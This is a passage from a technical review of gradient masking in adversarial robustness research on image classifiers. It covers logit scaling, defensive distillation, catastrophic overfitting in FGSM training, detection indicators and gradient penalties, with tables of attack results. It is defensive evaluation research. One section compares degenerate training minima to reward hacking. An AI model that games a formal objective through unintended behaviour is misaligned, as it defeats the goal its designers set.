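The loss-gradient has shrunk more than $10^{18}$-fold, which would satisfy almost any penalty on its size.

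FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's components, so a tiny gradient alone does not stop them, but rounding disrupts them. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability is now stored as exactly 1, so its term drops out of the loss gradient and only the wrong class's term remains. At margins of around 90 to 100, the wrong class's probability rounds to 0, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

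Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every component of its loss-gradient was zero, and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective. They also designed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 6, 1 and −2, with the first class correct, it equals −5/8. For 60, 10 and −20 it is −50/80, the same value. One of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack uses this loss and the other uses the cross-entropy.

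Defensive distillation makes a network's logits larger. A first network is trained with its logits divided by a temperature $T$ inside the softmax. A second network of the same size is trained to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs with $T$ set back to 1. Because its logits were divided by $T$ during training, the second network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that, for handwritten digits and $T=100$, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

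Distillation had cut the success rate of an earlier attack to 0.45%. That attack gave changes in every logit equal weight, including logits too negative to affect the output. Carlini and Wagner used the softmax output instead, and divided the logits by 100 first so that its gradients would not vanish. Their attack made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed slightly more pixels, so distillation had added no protection.

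Ordinary training can have the same effect. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers without a defence to decide whether a bubble on a ballot was marked. For a 20-layer network trained on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the loss-gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images. They traced one such zero by hand in a similar network, where the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6 and the wrong class's probability, about $3\times10^{-43}$, was computed as zero. PGD on the cross-entropy left the first network's robust accuracy at 100% even with a limit of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. PGD on the numerator of the DLR loss reduced robust accuracy to zero at the same limit.

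### Masking, robustness and non-differentiability

A network becomes more robust when its decision boundary moves away from the data. Masking makes the boundary harder for gradient-based attacks to find, wherever it is, so a network can be both masked and robust. Under the logit-based attack, the ballot network with zero gradients still classified 92% of images correctly at a perturbation limit of 32/255. The zero gradients had hidden its weakness to larger perturbations, but it was somewhat robust to small ones.

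Masking is also different from non-differentiability. A ReLU network has no derivative where two linear pieces meet, but inputs almost never fall there, so attacks still work well. Logit scaling masks gradients even though it is a smooth operation. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient to follow, but Papernot and colleagues noted that perturbations computed on a smoothed version often fool it.

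### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking, all based on comparisons between attacks. One sign is an iterative attack that does worse than FGSM. The iterative attack can start with the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. Another sign is a gradient-free attack that does better than a gradient-based one, because an attacker with gradients can do everything that a gradient-free attacker can. A third sign is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) extends the comparison to attacks transferred from a similar substitute network, which should do worse than attacks on the network itself.

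Changing the limit on perturbation size can also reveal gradient masking. A higher limit only gives the attacker more options, so robust accuracy should never rise. But on a ballot network whose training data also included ambiguous marks, Mahmood and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 17% at 4/255 and 65% at 16/255 with the cross-entropy loss. The logit-based loss gave zero at both limits. With no limit, the attacker can turn any image into one from another class, so accuracy should reach zero.

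Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this work. Their six indicators detect:

- zero or unavailable gradients;
- a loss that fluctuates strongly around the input;
- an attack that finds an adversarial example and then discards it;
- a search that stops while it is still improving;
- a perturbation that fools a stand-in model but not the real one;
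- an attack that fails even without a size limit.

Several of these failures come from the attack itself rather than the network's gradients. For instance, Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had succeeded. One defence had a robust accuracy of 48% only because its evaluation stopped after 10 steps; running 100 steps reduced it to 0%. For defensive distillation, the indicators for unavailable gradients and for unlimited attacks both fired, and computing the attack from the logits cut robust accuracy from 95% to 1%.

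The check without a size limit can raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran it on six well-regarded robust classifiers, with ten images each, and called all six evaluations unreliable because on each classifier some attacks failed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) also tested one of these classifiers, which had been trained with additional unlabelled images, and PGD without a size limit reduced its accuracy to zero. The alarm was therefore probably caused by the attack, not the network. A clean result on all six indicators also proves little, as Pintor and colleagues point out, because the indicators cover only known failures.

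### Gomes's benchmark

Gomes compared 25 networks on CIFAR-10 to measure the extent of masking, not just its presence. Three had no defence. Eleven used simple methods, including the Jacobian regularization of Jakubovitz and Giryes, which penalises logit-gradients, and adversarial training with FGSM, PGD or Step-ll, which takes a single step towards the least likely class. The other eleven used published defences. Gomes attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs.

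From the results, Gomes judged that six networks masked their gradients, and then tested five cheaper metrics:

- the average length of the loss-gradient;
- the cosine similarity between the FGSM perturbation and one from ten-step PGD, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated;
- PGD collinearity, the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at successive PGD steps;
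- linearization error, the relative gap between a logit after a perturbation and its linear prediction;
- "robustness information", which compares the direction of the gradient at the image with its direction at the nearest boundary point that an attack could find.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, with a limit of 8/255 for every attack, and the two metrics that Gomes considered best.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Judged masked |
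|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 81.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.29 | 0.17 | no |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | no |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28 | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | no |
| Step-ll, 8/255 | 74.0 | 31.5 | 23.5 | 41.0 | 21.0 | 0.64 | 0.51 | no |
| Step-ll, 16/255 | 70.5 | 57.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | yes |
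| FGSM, 8/255 | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 26.0 | 0.70 | 0.56 | no |
| FGSM, 8/255, unstable run | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.06 | yes |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | yes |
| PGD, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | no |
| PGD, 16/255 | 53.5 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 | 0.79 | 0.68 | no |
| Jacobian regularization, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 0.58 | 0.43 | no |
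| Jacobian regularization, λ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.50 | no |
| Jacobian regularization, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 0.57 | no |
| Clipped weight updates | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 | yes |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | yes |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 | yes |
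| Nine other published defences (range) | 77.5–90.0 | 40.5–68.0 | 35.5–66.5 | 48.0–70.0 | 33.5–61.5 | 0.65–0.77 | 0.53–0.67 | no |

The individual warning signs were poor at detecting masking in the six masked networks. PGD without a size limit left accuracy above zero, a sign of masking, on only one of them, Adversarial Interpolation, where 4% remained. At the size limit tested, SPSA never beat PGD by more than half a point. SPSA left 41% accuracy on the network trained with clipped weight updates, while AutoAttack left none, which shows that a gradient-free attack can be too weak to expose masking.

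The gap between FGSM and AutoAttack detected masking better. It was at least 32 points for every masked network and at most 12.5 points for every other defended one. FGSM-trained networks had the widest gaps, a sign of catastrophic overfitting. But the ordinary ResNet-18 also had a gap of 43 points after 100 epochs, and its FGSM–PGD similarity and collinearity were as low as those of the worst masked networks. These tests measure how well a single gradient points towards the worst perturbation, and it can point badly even in an undefended network.

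Gomes chose the similarity and the collinearity because they correlated most closely with the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. That correlation partly follows from their definitions, since both depend on how far PGD departs from its first step. Linearization error at 8/255 and gradient length also correlated well with the gap, while robustness information had the weakest correlation.

Gomes treats a long gradient as a sign of masking, but logit scaling shortens the loss gradient. On training images, the average gradient length was 0.0015 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.0021 for Feature Scatter, compared with 0.0049 for the network trained with PGD at 8/255. So gradient length can be misleading in either direction. The accuracies also appear to come from only a few hundred images, and the paper still contains drafting notes, so small differences in the table mean little.

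The networks with Jacobian regularization showed no sign of masking. Their gradients were small and about as informative as those of adversarially trained networks, but the networks were much less robust. At λ = 1, the average loss gradient on test images had a length of 0.025, close to the 0.020 of the network trained with PGD at 8/255, and accuracy on clean images was also similar. But robust accuracy was 10% for the regularized network and 27.5% for the PGD-trained one. The linear approximation was about equally good for both at a step of 8/255, but at 16/255 its error was 2.4 for the regularized network and 0.6 for the PGD-trained one.

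### Planting an adversarial example

Comparing attacks cannot expose a weakness that all of them miss. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test an attack on a problem they know has a solution. For each test image, they draw some random perturbations well inside the size limit and others exactly at the limit. They replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to put the two groups in different classes. If it separates them perfectly, every sampled point at the limit is an adversarial example for the original image. They then run the attack from the original evaluation and count how often it finds an adversarial example.

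They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as before. Otherwise, replacing the last layer could remove the masking that logit scaling causes.

If the planted examples are too easy to find, any attack passes the test, so Zimmermann and colleagues compare each attack with a random search that makes about as many attempts. If the test is too hard, even a good attack may fail. They required a success rate of 95%, and the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences did not reach it.

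One of the 11 was a gradient regularizer with a target saliency map. In *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021) trained a network so that its saliency map resembled that of a second, already trained network. They then restricted the target to the most salient 90% of pixels and lowered that share in steps to 50%. They reported 54.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even under AutoAttack. Their original attack found only 4% of the planted examples.

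Zimmermann and colleagues traced the problem to the evaluation code, which let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%. The network's gradients had not caused the error in the evaluation, but training on saliency maps had clearly not made the network robust.

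Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, which sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted problem cannot expose this flaw because its classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. The other evaluated Feature Scatter, one of the masked networks in Gomes's benchmark. Random search alone found more than 75% of the planted examples for this network, so the test was too easy to be informative. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The test also needs adapting for networks that do not end in a linear layer.

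### Certified bounds

Attacks can miss harmful perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A certified bound gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label. Masking cannot inflate this lower limit, because the proof covers every perturbation below that size, including those that attacks miss.

One of the guarantees that Finlay and Oberman derived is the margin divided by the greatest gradient length. This is a certified bound only if that length is a true maximum. Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER showed that an estimate from samples is not enough.

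However, certified bounds are often loose. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at large perturbations on CIFAR-10, and Zimmermann and colleagues still saw a gap in 2022. If a proof covers 30% of test images and the best attack leaves 60% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 60%. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the difference is due to masking, a weak attack or a loose proof.

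## Training that teaches a network to mask its gradients

Gomes notes that some networks learn to mask their gradients during training, without any design feature that causes it. The clearest case is adversarial training with a single-step attack such as FGSM. To first order, this training adds a multiple of the loss gradient's L1 norm to the training loss, so it should act much like a gradient regularizer, but it can produce a network that resists FGSM and few other attacks.

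### Two ways to lower the same loss

The aim of adversarial training is to lower the highest loss that any perturbation within the limit can cause. FGSM training instead lowers the loss at the one perturbed input that FGSM picks:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a flexible enough network can bring this loss close to zero in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the limit raises the loss much. Or the loss can bend so sharply near each training point that a straight line no longer approximates it, and the single-step attack misses the harmful perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate global minimum.

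Suppose that the loss along the FGSM direction, after a step of size $t$ between 0 and $\epsilon$, is

$$\ell(t)=0.1+3\sin(\pi t/\epsilon).$$

The slope at $t=0$ is $3\pi/\epsilon$, so the linear approximation predicts that a full step raises the loss by 9.4. The loss actually rises to 3.1 halfway through the step, where the correct class has a probability of less than 5%, and returns to 0.1 at the end. FGSM training evaluates the loss only after the full step, so it does not correct the peak, but an attack that takes smaller steps can stop near it.

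Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using single-step attacks towards the least likely class. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 network, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients had become misleading without vanishing, since their average length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one.

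The trained network's gradients were worse attack directions than random ones. The single-step attack gave the network an error rate of 26.6%, little more than the 22% on clean images. Two gradient steps raised the error rate to 58.3%, but a random step followed by one gradient step raised it to 64.8%.

Training had weakened the single-step attack itself, so the network had not simply memorised how to classify the attack's perturbations. Perturbations computed on the trained network caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4 network, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

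Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several kinds of network. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises only a little in a robust one. In masked networks, it rises sharply close to the image and then falls rapidly, much as in the sine example.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the FGSM step on a network that had lost its robustness during training with a fixed $\epsilon$. Accuracy stayed high at some sizes, such as 6/255, and dropped sharply at others, such as 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. Their plots of the loss around one image show the decision boundary beginning to wrap around the image and its FGSM counterpart a few batches before robustness collapses. The network then misclassifies points in the region between the two, and PGD finds them.

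### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. After plain FGSM training, the network classified 85% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

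Wong and colleagues' main result was that a small change, starting FGSM from a random point within the limit, could prevent this. Robust accuracy was then 44%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to zero. Training against PGD gave 51% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. Stopping plain FGSM training just before the collapse gave 39% robust accuracy, but accuracy on clean images was only 71%.

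Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed the collapse in a similar network with the same limit. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had stayed at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step had been finding nearly the worst perturbation. The timing varies between experiments; *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a collapse around epoch 13, and the same failure with a different one-step attack.

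To measure how the loss surface changed, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the loss-gradient at an image with the loss-gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ within the limit. They call the average cosine between the two gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

It equals 1 if the loss is linear around the image. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

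Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a single convolutional layer of four filters, each of which scans the image for one small pattern. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they found no individual filters that caused the problem.

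### Gradient alignment as a remedy

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every input component by exactly $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$, so a network might become robust only at those values. In support of this, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network lay further inside the $\epsilon$ limit than those against a robust one.

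Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation by restricting every PGD perturbation during training to the values $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so an iterative attack does not need the extra variety. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. The random start also stopped working at larger perturbation limits, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

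Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to FGSM training:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big).$$

GradAlign is itself a gradient regularizer, but it compares the gradient's direction, not its length, at two points a finite distance apart. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 45.1% for FGSM with a random start and 50.0% for PGD training. At 16/255, the figures were 28.9%, 0% and 33.2%, respectively. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy to 44.5% and 20.6%, so the weaker attack had overstated its robustness, but most of that robustness was real. Double backpropagation made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

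### Explanations and remedies since 2020

Two later papers describe what the network has learned when it collapses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data to control a network's answer. In this view, the network overfits to the perturbation as it would to a trigger. Both accounts are compatible with a sharply bent loss surface, since they describe what the network responds to rather than the shape of its loss.

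Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, adjusts the FGSM step size. It uses the change in the gradient to estimate how far the loss stays roughly linear, and shortens the next step when the loss bends. It needs no extra passes through the network because it reuses the gradients from making the perturbation and from training on the perturbed image. The cosine between these gradients also gives an early warning. In one run, it began to drop about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

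On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier remedies kept less than 2%. Teymourian and colleagues credit both varied perturbations and the adaptive step size, but their test suggests the benefit comes mostly from the step size. Removing the step-size rule lowered PGD accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation lowered it only to 45.4%. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the length of the step matters more than its randomness.

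In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average of its weights. Within 100 batches, the network's accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The network with averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46%.

Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the training loss creates almost no pressure to undo the drift. The path may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan trained on softened labels, and if the measured loss also used them, it could not fall below roughly 1.5 even for a perfect classifier. A 7.5% change in the total loss would then be a larger share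 of the part that training can reduce.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%, given so few runs. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

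The next table shows accuracy (%) under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Pan took the other methods' results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares over twenty fast methods using the same architectures and training schedules, without extra data.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
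| N-FGSM (stronger noise, no clipping) | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| NuAT (penalty on logit differences across a batch) | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Pan's method | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps each network's checkpoint that was most accurate against PGD on held-out images. NuAT's results show that a remedy can work on one dataset and fail on another. Pan's reset never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet in the runs reported in the table, so those results come from the logit penalties alone.

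### Masking as a side effect of private training

Masking can also appear when training isn't aimed at robustness. Differentially private training limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example from the finished network. At each update, it shortens each example's weight gradient to a length of at most $C$, the clip norm, then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Earlier work reported that some settings also made networks harder to attack.

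Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger tested this in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, using two small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. In one architecture, with $C=10$ and $\sigma$ of 2 or 3, the success rate of PGD stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Yet a gradient-free attack that only observes the network's decisions, with a Euclidean limit of 1, fooled these networks on 98% and 94% of images, compared with 19% for the same architecture without private training.

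The private networks' internal gradients were more often exactly zero than those of non-private networks, and the nonzero ones were much larger. At the first fully connected layer, they ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 in the non-private networks. Boenisch and colleagues suspect that the resulting numerical instability keeps PGD from finding useful directions.

The clip norm and the noise seem to matter in combination. The gradient-free attack succeeded on 17% of images with $C=10$ and no noise, and on 26% with $\sigma=3$ and $C=1$. The noise grows with the product of $C$ and $\sigma$, so a high clip norm makes the same $\sigma$ far more disruptive. The architecture also matters, because the second network showed no plateau under PGD with the same settings.

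Boenisch and colleagues then deliberately chose settings that masked gradients. One such network appeared more robust than the non-private one even under a strong optimisation-based attack, which needed an average perturbation of 1.82 to fool it, compared with 1.20 for the non-private network. But the gradient-free attack fooled it on 83% of images with perturbations limited to only 1.

### The comparison with reward hacking

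Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designers did not intend. Here the formal objective is a low loss at the input that FGSM picks, and the intended one is a low loss at the worst input within the limit. These two losses are nearly equal when the loss function is close to linear. But the network's weights determine the gradient that FGSM uses, so they affect both the strength of the attack and how well the network resists it.

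Ensemble adversarial training removes part of this influence by taking some perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. In two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the loss found by an iterative attack, up from 7%. The highest error rate under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The training reduced the masking, but iterative attacks on the networks themselves succeeded about as often as before.

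The comparison is weaker as an account of how the masking arises. In FGSM training, the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, because the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The update lowers the loss at the attacked input but has no term that directly favors a weaker attack. Pan's measurements also suggest that the weights drift into the collapsed state without much immediate reduction in the training loss. Still, accuracy under FGSM doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, so training does benefit once the attack has failed.

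Masking under differential privacy does not fit the comparison, because the training objective contains no attack or input gradient and so does not reward masking.

### How far this applies to a pure gradient penalty

FGSM training evaluates the network at perturbed inputs but a pure gradient penalty does not, which is a serious objection to treating catastrophic overfitting as evidence about gradient regularizers. In the sine example, the bent loss satisfies FGSM training because it is low again after a full step, but its steep slope at the image would make a gradient penalty large. The longer gradients in Tramèr and colleagues' masked network also support this objection.

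Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments support the objection. They added a penalty on the squared length of the loss-gradient to FGSM training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the penalty prevented the collapse and kept robust accuracy at 46.7%. At 16/255, robust accuracy averaged 13.6%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs, so the protection was unreliable. But at both sizes the penalty counteracted the masking that FGSM training produces. The networks with Jacobian regularization in Gomes's benchmark showed no sign of masking.

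Despite this objection, there is still evidence that a few hundred batches of ordinary training on real images can create sharp local features around the data, and that accuracy on clean images can improve at the same time. A gradient penalty would favour a different shape, flat at the image and steeper nearby. It would also push towards that shape more directly than the FGSM update does, because it uses double backpropagation.

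Pan's work includes a case between the two. The penalty on logit differences normally compares the attacked image with the clean one. If it uses the attack's random starting point instead, it measures the change along the gradient the attack just followed. The network can then lower the penalty by flattening that direction alone. Pan reports that this creates a feedback loop of masking and destroys robustness, but the individual results are less clear. The one listed run with this starting point kept 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while three runs that left out the clean image and used a heavier penalty ended between 5% and 8%.

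## Whether penalising gradient size changes behaviour at a distance

Since 2017, researchers have trained networks with explicit penalties on gradient size and attacked them with increasingly reliable methods.

### Transferred attacks on small networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and a set of letters (notMNIST). They compared the gradient penalty with defensive distillation and with FGSM training at a perturbation size of 0.3. They computed FGSM perturbations for each network, then tested every network on all the perturbations.

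The gradient-regularized networks resisted perturbations made for other networks well. FGSM training sometimes did slightly better against perturbations up to size 0.3, but the gradient penalty generally did better against larger ones. The gradient-regularized networks seemed much more vulnerable to perturbations computed from their own gradients, and those perturbations fooled all the other networks about equally well.

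Masking produces the opposite pattern, in which a network resists perturbations computed from its own gradients but fails on those transferred from other networks. The distilled networks behaved this way. On two of the three datasets, their loss-gradients had mostly vanished, so FGSM left the images unchanged, but perturbations from any other network still made them misclassify images.

A small study with 11 people also suggests that the penalty changed behaviour. An iterative attack altered the pixels of MNIST digits until the network gave a chosen wrong answer or the attack reached its distortion limit. Participants thought that 16.4% of the images made by attacking the gradient-regularized network looked most like the wrong digit, against 2.0% for an undefended network, so fooling the regularized network more often meant changing which digit people saw.

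Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy only under single-step attacks. They also chose the penalty's strength by how well it worked against transferred FGSM perturbations, so their results don't establish how robust the networks were to an attacker with full access.

### A penalty measured over a short step

Finlay and Oberman tested more directly for masking in networks trained with their penalty on the change in loss over a step of 0.01. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, one of them gradient-free, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but another attack found a smaller one for a significant share, so using PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

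The table gives error rates (%) on CIFAR-10 for ReLU networks.

| Training | Clean images | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.4 | 70.8 | 98.9 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5 | 24.9 | 70.4 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0 | 18.5 | 58.7 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 53.9 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 46.0 | 12.1 |

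A change of 8/255 in every component of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, roughly 170 times the step used to compute the penalty. The penalty still cut the error at that distance from 98.9% to 58.7%.

The true error rates are probably higher, because these attacks predate AutoAttack. In these tests, the network adversarially trained at 8/255 classified 54% of images correctly under attack. Croce and Hein later measured 44% for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in a similar way.

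Finlay and Oberman obtained a certified bound with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image and proves a distance within which the averaged classifier's prediction stays the same. At a Euclidean distance of 0.25, the certificate covered 53% of test images for the network regularized with λ = 1, 60% for a network trained specifically for smoothing, and 10% for the undefended network, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. At a distance of 1, coverage for the regularized network also fell to 10%.

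The certificate applies to the averaged classifier rather than the network itself, but it still helps show whether the network satisfied the gradient penalty only superficially. Averaging over noise would largely remove local changes much narrower than the noise, so a network that had flattened its loss only through such changes should have scored about as badly as the undefended one.

Finlay and Oberman's other bound, which uses the linearization error $\omega$, is weaker evidence because they had to estimate $\omega$ from samples. For the network with λ = 1, the bound on classification error at 8/255 was 55.3%, but their attacks raised the error to 58.7%.

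On ImageNet, the benefit faded quickly with distance. Finlay and Oberman measured the top-5 error of a ResNet-50. With λ = 1, the penalty cut this error from 90.2% to 52.8% at 2/255, but only from 98.9% to 95.9% at 8/255. The penalty used the gradient's Euclidean length, which is not the matching norm for these perturbations.

These results support a penalty measured over a finite step, but they provide less evidence about a penalty on the exact gradient, which barely shortened the gradients on CIFAR-10 at the same weight.

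### A transformer trained on natural images alone

The strongest evidence for the exact penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who trained a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activations, on ImageNet. They minimised

$$0.8\,L(x,y)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1,$$

where $\epsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Training started from an ordinary pretrained network, ran for 100 epochs and used no adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy (%) on clean images and under AutoAttack.

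| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training, three PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy against perturbations of 4/255, and slightly higher accuracy on clean images. The two methods nearly tied on smaller perturbations, but this may overstate how well the penalty works, since the adversarially trained network had trained only against perturbations of 4/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.5 points.

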